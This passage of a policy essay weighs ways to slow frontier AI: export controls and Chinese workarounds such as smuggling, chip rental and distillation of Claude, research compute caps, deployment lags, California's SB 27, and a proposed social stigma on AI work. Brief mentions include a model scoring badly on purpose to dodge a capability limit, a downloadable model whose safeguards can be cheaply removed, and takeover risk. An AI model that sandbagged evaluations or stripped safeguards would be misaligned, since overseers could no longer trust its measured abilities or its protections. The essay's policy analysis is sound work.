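The gap in production is much wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's output in 2026 will be only 1% to 2% of American production. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests an even smaller share, since it expects that Huawei would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia if it increased its output a hundredfold by 2027. These estimates differ widely, but all imply that Chinese developers could not have close to a seventh of American compute if they relied on Huawei. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia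 chips they bought, rented or smuggled.

### Chinese models

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the start of 2026, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In November 2026, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might slip to nine months behind, and cited export controls and a crackdown on copying among the causes.

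The lag is smaller in some fields. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China argues that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cites an American AI developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute.

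A lag of six to nine months is shorter than the chip shortage would suggest. A developer with a seventh of a rival's compute would be about a year behind, according to Whitfill and colleagues' formula. That comparison is rough, because the formula describes a single company, while many developers share China's chips. The controls did not cause the whole lag, since American companies were ahead before 2022 and would probably have outspent Chinese ones anyway. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the lag the controls caused.

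### Ways around the controls

Smugglers typically buy chips through companies in third countries and ship them to China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If most of them were H100s, 140,000 chips would provide more compute than Horinger has today.

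Until the November rule, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent time on one instead of smuggling it, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The chip stayed in another country, so nobody had exported it to China. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre business under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agency, and that it delayed sanctions for months. In late November, the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

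In Rhodium Group's scenarios, if the United States stopped smuggling, controlled remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, its compute lead over China in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. Without these measures, smuggled, rented and licensed chips would provide about half of Chinese companies' compute that year. By Whitfill and colleagues' formula, losing half of its compute delays a company by about four months.

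Making its own chips is China's slowest way around the controls. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. These equal about 690,000 H100s in computing power, or about 60% of Colossus 2. Not all of these chips were truly domestic, because TSMC made a large stock of the processors for an intermediary before discovering in 2024 that they were going to Huawei. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had postponed selling its AI chips worldwide because demand in China far exceeded supply.

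High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main constraint on Chinese AI chip production for now. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories learn to make it. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made in 2028, it would produce only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

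A Chinese developer can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release.

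In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. One was Z.AI, the international name of Zhipu, so distillation may be part of the reason its model did so well at hacking. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

The agencies wrote that distillation significantly shortens development, but nobody has published a credible estimate of how many months it saves. If each of DeepSeek's exchanges had been 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), they would have totalled 1.5 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion in the main training run of its V3 model. But a small number of worked examples can teach a model a great deal about reasoning or using tools once it has learned the basics, so the benefit may be greater than the volume of text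 suggests. Anthropic argues that its findings strengthen the case for export controls, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported the controls, though the agencies' account broadly agrees with its own.

Better algorithms are a less controversial explanation for China's progress. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the chip analyst Brendan Burke argues that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to find forms of attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, that need less computation. These reduced the calculations about tenfold. Attention is only part of a model's work, so training as a whole does not become ten times cheaper. Another analyst quoted there, Ameya Kanitkar, found that Chinese models handled about 75% of companies' engineering tasks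 reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and American companies can adopt them too, which limits how much these methods narrow the gap.

### A longer lead or a stronger Chinese chip industry

Supporters of the controls point to the chip shortage and its effects on Chinese developers. DeepSeek had to delay training its next model because it used Huawei's chips, according to SemiAnalysis, and was still running most of its services on Western chips in 2025. Somala and Bye conclude that the controls restrict Huawei's most important ways of expanding and make it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

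Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, and other critics argue that tighter controls speed up China's move to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. There is some evidence for this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* reports that Chinese buyers are increasingly under orders to buy local chips, and that Huawei makes up for its weaker processors by connecting very large numbers of them. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. This is hard to believe, because Huawei could not meet demand at home a year later.

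China was trying to build its own chips long before the controls began in 2022. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* dates the effort to years before the AI boom, so selling China more Nvidia chips would not have ended it. The controls probably sped it up, because they guaranteed Chinese chipmakers customers who had previously preferred Nvidia.

How much this matters depends on timing. Rhodium Group has projected how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030, which allows a rough test.

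| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 | 3 |
| Strict, well-enforced controls | 17 | 5 |

For any given rate of growth in Chinese production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. The critics' argument works only if strict controls cause the faster growth. In that case, the relevant comparison is between the top left and bottom right of the table, which both show a fivefold lead. So on these figures, even if the critics are right, strict controls would not reduce the US lead in 2030, and they would make it larger in the meantime. After 2030, China would have a stronger chip industry and the United States would have less influence over it. The controls therefore look better to people who expect transformative AI this decade than to those who expect it in the 2040s.

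### A compute limit for everyone

The export controls probably did little to slow frontier AI. Nvidia has generally been able to sell all the advanced chips it can get made, so the chips it could not sell in China went to other buyers, many of them American. The controls may even have sped up the leading companies slightly by leaving more chips for them. Slowing everyone would require reducing the total number of chips or the work that companies do with them, and the controls were not designed to do either.

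Several ways around the controls also depend on others not being subject to them. Smugglers need a large legal market to divert chips from, and a developer can rent chips abroad only if some country permits it. Distillation helps followers much more than leaders because it requires a better model to copy. A worldwide limit would make all of these methods harder to use, so China's success in staying within nine months of the frontier is weak evidence that such a limit would fail. The limit would do much less to prevent progress from better algorithms, or to restrain a country that made its own chips and refused to take part.

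A general limit on frontier development would face more resistance at home than the export controls, which mostly cost chipmakers foreign sales. Even with mostly foreign sales at stake, Nvidia twice designed chips to fit just under the thresholds, and the government repeatedly changed course. A general limit would restrict the richest American technology companies, which already own millions of chips.

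Some supporters of pacing value the export controls mainly because they make it safer for the United States to slow down. According to Rhodium Group's summary, Anthropic and others argue that the country can safely pace its own development only if it also slows China. Parrack considers the American advantage in compute large enough to make pacing safe, though he discusses the objection that export controls might fail. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that the United States would also have to secure restraint from China.

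Agreeing on a joint limit with China might be easier than talk of a race suggests. Kyle Chan testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers were more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. But after four years of controls designed to keep it behind, China would have good reason to suspect that a proposal for a joint limit had the same purpose.

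## Capping the compute that companies spend on research

Lawmakers in Europe and America already use compute to decide which AI developers to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, work to reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers above it must publish details of each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10^26 FLOP and required companies to report their largest training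 runs and safety test results to the federal government.

None of these rules limits how fast companies can develop AI. A developer that crosses a threshold takes on duties, and if it fulfils them it may train a model ten times larger as soon as it has the chips. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, but that restricts the model's use without slowing research on the next one.

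Several proposals from 2026 would slow development directly. Leicht sorts them into three kinds. Input limits reduce the resources that go into development, safety gates hold a company back until it meets a safety standard, and speed limits cap progress over a given period. The most detailed plans are for a research compute cap, which is an input limit.

### From a log of every job to a cap

Outsiders cannot see how an AI company divides its chips between research and customers, so Larsen and Dean's plan begins by requiring each company to keep a database that accounts for every hour of work by every AI chip. For a research job, the database would record the job's owner, the type of chip, the code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a customer's request, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether that text was later used in training.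 An AI agent can start experiments on its own, so auditors would need the recorded links between jobs to trace them.

The company then converts its chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the work they do into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand. Anything that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes AI safer. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and using AI internally to support either. The company counts spare chips, broken chips and newly installed racks separately as idle compute.

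Next, the company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its method and an error estimate. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work, which it picks at random, giving larger projects a higher chance of selection. Larsen and Dean would start by putting these disclosures in the safety plans that SB 53 already requires, then later move them to financial filings or a similar channel, where a false statement carries real liability.

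An outside auditor then checks the figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides this job into two checks: that the chips the auditor can see do what the company reports, and that the company has no other chips. Lifland argues that almost every pacing rule needs the second check, including rules that never mention compute, because a company could break any of them on chips nobody was monitoring.

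The company lowers the share of compute that goes to capabilities work only after this. Larsen and Dean's example company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and another 2% on serving customers whose conversations it later trains on, which also counts as capabilities work. They illustrate a cut to 20%, but their estimate of the delay assumes a 15% cap. The last column below shows the 15% cap, with the freed compute divided among the other uses in their existing proportions.

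| Use of compute | No cap | Cut to 20% | Cap of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | 66% | 20% | 15% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 55% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% | 12% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% | 12% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 7% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

A company with 100,000 chips would cut the number it uses for capabilities work from 66,000 to 15,000, or by 77%. It would keep all its chips and could serve nearly three times as many requests, so it might earn more in the short run. That makes a cap easier for companies to accept than a limit on buying chips. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move compute from research to customers without a law requiring it.

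### How long a cap would delay progress

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate a year's delay, assuming that the cap starts in January 2027. They published the estimate in November 2026, so it describes what a prompt and well-enforced policy could do. The real start would almost certainly be later.

Two rough calculations give similar estimates of the delay. In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, a one-off loss of 77% of a company's compute puts it about nine months behind, although the formula leaves out any acceleration from AI doing the research. The second calculation uses an AI Futures Project estimate, cited in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same ratio holds for a cut, a company with 23% of its former research compute would move at about 36% of its former speed, so six months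 of progress would take seventeen months, a delay of eleven. Neither is strong evidence, because both assume that progress responds smoothly to a very large cut.

A cap on research's share of compute also becomes less restrictive as a company's total compute grows. If that total increased 4.5-fold a year, the recent rate for training runs, then after about a year a 15% share would equal the amount of compute the company used for research before the cap. Research compute would then keep growing as fast as before. The cap therefore causes a single delay, and a regulator who wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the cap.

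Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to negotiate something more durable. Their group had earlier suggested stricter limits. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities.

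Like other limits on how companies use their chips, a cap would leave an overhang. Forethought raises this problem with Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal in which the United States and China pause improvements in software while they continue to build data centres. If compute grew 100-fold during the pause and the deal then collapsed, the intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast, so a year of progress would take a couple of weeks. A one-year cap would leave a much smaller overhang, since capabilities research would continue and compute would have less time to grow.

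Some opponents of slowing AI would rather find compute for safety without delaying anything. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to make a catastrophe less likely, but can take only a limited amount of service from customers and must let each capability arrive by a deadline. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces it to 51% without delaying any capability. A 25% chance falls to 14%. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

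This result is a serious challenge to research caps, since it suggests most of the benefit comes from more safety research and little from the delay. But the deadlines prevent the regulator in the model from trying a long slowdown, and the result depends on how much extra chips can speed up safety research. Carlsmith and others who want a slowdown think safety researchers mainly lack time.

### Making companies wait to use their newest models

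A deployment lag makes a company wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. The best-known proposal comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for a law covering risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and general pacing of the frontier. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

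Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei said that it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

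A waiting period does not stop research, because the company carries on with its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give this as the reason the delay is so short. A two-month wait matters little while progress is slow. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the longest tasks a two-month-old model can handle are about 18% shorter than the newest model's. If AI sped up research until the horizon doubled every month, they would be 75% shorter. The wait therefore matters most during an intelligence explosion, when the new models it keeps out of research are much stronger than the previous ones.

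Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the delay to AI that fully automates AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
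|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

In his estimates for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei argued in an earlier essay that pacing could greatly reduce the danger if it gained an extra year or two. By these estimates, the wait he now proposes would gain about a third of a year.

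Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day version hopelessly inadequate. Even if self-improving AI needed six more generations to become extremely powerful, six waits would add only 84 days. Lifland views it more favorably, partly because it gives Anthropic practice. Delaying a training run gains even less time if research continues meanwhile. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay of its next run gains only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company keeps developing better methods while it waits, and it uses them all when the run starts.

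A compute cap and a deployment lag work well together. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), writing under usernames, rate caps as similar to lags or slightly better overall, but would prefer both. The cap would slow progress immediately, and the lag would restrain it later, once AI did most of the research.

OpenAI has suggested another approach, in which companies would share a limit based on the results of training. This is a speed limit in Leicht's sense. Unlike a compute cap, it would not become weaker as methods improved, because better algorithms would count towards the limit as well as more chips. But it requires a measure of ability that everyone trusts. For rules of this general kind, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests to make cheating harder. A company might still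 make its model score badly on purpose. It would also learn only after training the model that it had exceeded the limit, whereas it can plan its use of chips in advance.

### California's SB 27

These ideas first reached a legislature on 7 December 2026, when State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is one of its sponsors. The bill contains both a cap and a lag, which would start on 1 April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and have advised another of its sponsors, so the many weaknesses they list in *Analyzing SB 27* deserve attention.

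SB 27 covers a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting both compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. It would cap the share of compute that such a developer could use for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The developer would also have to wait for a lag to end before using a model to automate frontier research, or using the model's output to materially improve frontier designs or training methods. The lag would begin when the developer last changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During the lag, the developer could still train and test the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security.

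The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the lag blank. A 60% cap would barely affect Larsen and Dean's example company, but a 15% cap would take away more than three-quarters of its research compute. Lifland and colleagues think the bill could gain about a year, but call this quite optimistic.

A California bill would give the state's Office of Emergency Services further powers in July 2027. The office could set compute limits, delay the use of models that automate AI research inside a company, and require that a minimum share of compute go to reducing risks, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reads the bill as also allowing absolute limits on how far capabilities may advance.

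Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on their models and compute use, and independent evaluators would verify these reports (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). The reports would include surveys of how much AI speeds up employees' work, which would help the state see whether an intelligence explosion was starting.

Senators introduced SB 27 as part of a package that also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Mowshowitz identifies the moratorium bill as SB 11. AB 1, a state assembly bill, would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP, place independent evaluators inside companies and strengthen enforcement. Like the existing thresholds, it would add to developers' duties without capping their research.

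### Ways around the limits

Leicht warns that input limits look fairly easy to game, most simply by calling capabilities research something else. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count all such work as capabilities research, but this would discourage some research that also improves safety. They accept that their basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. With further measures, they believe auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a developer that reported spending 15% on capabilities research might be spending 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

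Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' August proposal avoids some of these judgements by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the compute they count as safety research. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would have to reveal nearly all of it to its competitors.

SB 27 would do less to catch misreporting. Independent checks of the reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit companies itself before then. Developers could also choose how to count their operations and which chips to assign to research, and would choose whatever made the research share look smallest. Companies with a wide mix of chips would have the most options for doing this.

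Fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. The bill leaves this percentage blank too. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, which a company that spends billions on research might well pay. But false reports would be risky in a company whose employees could expose them. Larsen and Dean expect executives to check their own figures carefully if they are liable for them.

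The exemption for smaller models may be a bigger loophole, because the cap and the lag cover only models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s could reach that total in about two weeks at 40% of their top eight-bit speed, so a company with hundreds of thousands of chips could train many models just under the line. Lifland and colleagues think that methods are improving so fast that a new model below the line can probably already beat the larger, older models that a lag of several months would allow. A company could then avoid the lag by automating its research with the small model. It might also escape the cap by doing its research on small models, or avoid coming under the law, because only spending on larger models counts towards the $1 billion.

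The spending test already gives universities and small firms most of the protection that supporters might claim for an exemption, since very few organisations spend $1 billion a year on frontier research. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. That looks like the most important correction to the bill apart from filling in the blanks.

A capped company could also let others do the research. A start-up could use a new frontier model for AI research immediately, and none of it would count towards the cap of the model's developer. The developer might then get the results through a purchase, a partnership or published papers. The ban on using what a new model produces to improve frontier systems might cover some of these cases, but it would be hard to prove where an idea came from. Larsen and Dean would make companies declare that they were not using outside compute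 in this way.

Even without these loopholes, SB 27 may come too late. Among the AI Futures Project's writers, the earliest median forecast for AI that can match top human AI researchers is May 2027, a month after the cap would start. The rest expect it later that year. The legislature's session doesn't begin in earnest until January, so passing such a law by April would be very fast. If automation takes several years longer than forecast, the start date matters less, and the state would have time to adjust the cap and set up proper audits.

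Mowshowitz supports the bill because he thinks action is urgent, but would have opposed one like it a year earlier for fear that it would be implemented badly or too aggressively. Those fears still seem reasonable, because the bill gives a state emergency office the difficult job of setting the speed of an industry. Leicht gives some people who want fast progress a reason to help design such limits anyway, since politicians who become frightened of AI may simply close a company or ban new models if no workable method exists.

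### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics suspect that large AI companies support pacing because it would protect them from competitors. Mowshowitz expects critics to say this about the California bills, and replies that the bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier companies and so would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Amodei also proposes measures that a company seeking protection would not want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go beyond a federal law in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits.

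These are good replies to the objection that the rules would burden small firms, but a uniform cap could still help the leaders. Under a 15% cap, a company needs almost six chips doing other work for every chip doing capabilities research. A company with many customers can use those other chips profitably. A well-funded challenger that had spent $1 billion on research but had few customers would have to rent out its spare chips or leave them idle. It could not catch up by devoting most of its compute to research, as Larsen and Dean's example company does today. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, has mixed feelings about SB 27 because it uses fractional caps. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would remove the advantage of having more customers, and it would not loosen as companies bought more chips. But it would be harder to set, because a number that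 was strict for one company might not affect another.

### Chinese competition

The most common objection to American limits is that Chinese developers would not have to obey them. Larsen and Dean estimate a year's delay, which is longer than the current Chinese lag of six to nine months, so a cap that slowed only American companies could let Chinese developers overtake them.

Parrack replies that the American advantage in compute matters more than the lead in research. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else. It could use those chips to run AI workers throughout its economy and to defend itself against AI attacks. Parrack adds that haste also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026,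 and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these problems.

The advantage is smaller for individual companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. If the American company obeyed a 15% cap and the Chinese company devoted 66% of its compute to capabilities work, the American company would have about a fifth less research compute than the Chinese one. American companies as a group would still have about twice as much as Chinese companies, but they compete with each other and keep their best methods secret. A 15% cap would therefore give up most of the American advantage in research speed, while a 30% cap would preserve much of it.

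Supporters of pacing also argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal. This is plausible because Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale, but an American cap would not affect the methods they invent themselves. And the closer they came to the frontier, the less there would be for them to copy, so the argument supports a short slowdown better than a long one.

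Lifland believes making superintelligence safe would require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint limit. If China refused, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei prefers to keep developing AI, but more slowly, while maintaining export controls and seeking cooperation with China on safety.

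The argument about copying applies less well to SB 27's deployment lag. Under the lag, a company could sell a new model immediately but would have to wait before using it in its own research. A Chinese developer that got access through a false account could distil the model or use it for AI research while the American company that built it was still barred from using it for research. A lag that also delayed release would remove this advantage, but customers would have to wait too.

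## The case for making frontier AI work shameful

A research cap needs a law, auditors and a definition of research. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks moral disgust could slow AI before any of these exist. He first made the argument in a 2023 essay for a contest on how likely artificial general intelligence was by 2043. He thought an angry public could cut off AI's supply of talent, money and hardware. Many forecasters had assumed all three would keep growing and had focused on how hard the technical problem was. In the essay Miller predicted a backlash without recommending one, but by September 2025 he was campaigning for it.

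### From disgust to delay

Miller argued that people tend to treat harmful things as evil, and that they judge the people responsible as well as the act. If AI research came to look evil, researchers would lose friends and partners, embarrass their parents and struggle to rent a flat. Miller expected most of them to leave the field, because they were used to admiration and could earn good money in cybersecurity or games.

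The stigma would extend to anyone who dealt with people doing frontier AI work. Many investors already avoid tobacco and weapons, and a large company that owned a small AI group might see its share price fall until it closed or sold the group. Cloud providers, banks, law firms and caterers would turn AI customers away. All this could happen without legislation, though Miller expected laws to follow, as bans on chemical weapons and human cloning followed public revulsion. Friends and colleagues would report offenders, which would make the laws easier to enforce. Disgust could take hold in both China and America, and Miller thought a worldwide ban was probably impossible without it.

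The process starts with anger, which Miller expected to come mainly from unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violence. To slow frontier research, people would have to be angry at the researchers, not just at employers who cut jobs or criminals who misuse AI. An early reader objected that, by the same reasoning, the internet and video games would have been banned. The anger would also have to come soon enough. Miller expected job losses to provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years, which was early enough for a forecast about 2043 but would be too late if AI matches the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's writers now expect.

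Most of the possible delay depends on the stigma spreading from researchers to investors and suppliers, since slower recruitment would gain far less time than slower growth in compute. But suppliers can refuse AI customers only if they can do without the business, and the largest suppliers now build AI themselves. Google designs its own AI chips, owns the data centres that house them and trains frontier models, so refusing to supply frontier AI would mean ending its own work on it. A law firm or a caterer can refuse more easily, but a rich AI company can find another. Towns that refuse to host data centres are a more serious obstacle.

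For disgust to spread to China, researchers there would have to fear the disapproval of people around them, and American campaigners can do little to cause that. Miller suggests persuading Xi Jinping that a superintelligence would take power away from the Communist Party. That might work, but it appeals to his self-interest and does not need a moral campaign.

The argument about enforcement is stronger. Miller points out that police will not use force against AI developers unless they believe the law is right, and that a large project employs too many people to keep its work secret from a hostile society. A small group of believers is less likely to be exposed, because it has far fewer friends and suppliers who might report it.

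### Whom to blame

In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, a speech to about 1,200 American conservatives, Miller (2025) warned that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion, and called for a global campaign to ostracise anyone trying to build it. In the comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, Miller widened the target to anyone "associated with" building it.

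Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected to that phrase. He wants heavy social costs for people responsible for building superintelligence, including those who work on frontier development. But a stigma on everyone associated with AI would also fall on engineers who make self-driving cars and people who work on AI in order to stop it. Habryka accepted that the public would never draw the line perfectly, and asked only that campaigners help to draw it in the right place. Miller largely agreed, and wanted better terms to distinguish narrow AI from attempts to build what he called a "Sand God". Miller has a personal interest in the distinction because he advises a start-up that uses AI for matchmaking.

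This concession exposes a weakness in the strategy. Human cloning is a fairly distinct activity, whereas "doing AI" covers everything from spam filters to superintelligence, all built with the same chips and methods. A research cap faces the same problem, but a regulator can write a definition and revise it. The best reply is that stigma can attach to organisations. Only a few companies train frontier models, their names are public, and several openly say they want to build superintelligence.

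Targeting companies leaves open how to treat their safety staff. Miller blames them too, arguing that their work makes the companies look responsible while development continues. Kaj Sotala, another participant, complained that the speech demonised much of the AI safety community and would lead sympathetic listeners to discount the people who had studied the danger most. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, the campaigner Holly Elmore goes further and accuses several respected figures of selling out, including the programme's host and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk.

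Sotala also feared that the speech would make AI a partisan issue. If conservatives hate AI as a liberal project, some liberals may decide to support it. Miller answered that advocates should appeal to each side's existing values, talking to conservatives about the dignity of work and to liberals about inequality. That is ordinary coalition-building, but the speech also called AI developers Bay Area atheists and political enemies. Many of them probably care little what a conservative audience thinks and would be more affected by contempt from their friends.

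Other critics would blame those in charge. One argued that scientists and engineers mostly escaped personal blame in campaigns against weapons and fossil fuels because campaigners targeted companies and politicians. The suffragette Constance Lytton described the policemen and prison guards she met as good people and blamed their leaders. Blaming only executives would spare the careful employees, but it would also give up most of Miller's mechanism, which works by making ordinary staff leave.

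### Whether to take a job at an AI company

The question of whether to work at a company building frontier AI is most painful for people who fear the technology and could get a job there. In 2025 Joe Rogero told software engineers who asked for advice that they should never work at one. He argued that these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that most of their safety work either contributes to this or excuses it. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers is a method for controlling models, but it also made chatbots marketable.

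Rogero also rejected the hope of becoming a whistleblower inside an AI company. Companies show their most sensitive work to senior staff, and an employee who exposes something is unlikely to see anything sensitive again. There may never be one moment when the danger becomes plain to outsiders, so the employee may wait too long. Rogero recommended policy work or a job with an independent safety organisation instead.

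Elmore (2025), who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, was blunter in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, telling worried employees to wake up and quit. Her main complaint is that these jobs keep people quiet. Some employees have signed secrecy agreements, and other people defer to friends at the companies or hope to be hired by one. She thinks employees would achieve more by pressuring the companies from outside.

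Several people defended such jobs in the replies. One, who writes as calebp, said they offer a chance to do well-funded safety research, influence colleagues, warn governments and give away part of a large salary. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought Elmore's advice was overstated and probably harmful. He suspected that ambitions for a job in AI policy silence people more than contact with AI companies does, and argued that the public takes critics more seriously if they have worked at an AI company.

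A third participant, Jason, did not take a side. He pointed out that most people think they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everyone. He suggested that anyone who takes such a job should live on much less than the salary, keep friends outside the company and publicly name the events that would make them leave.

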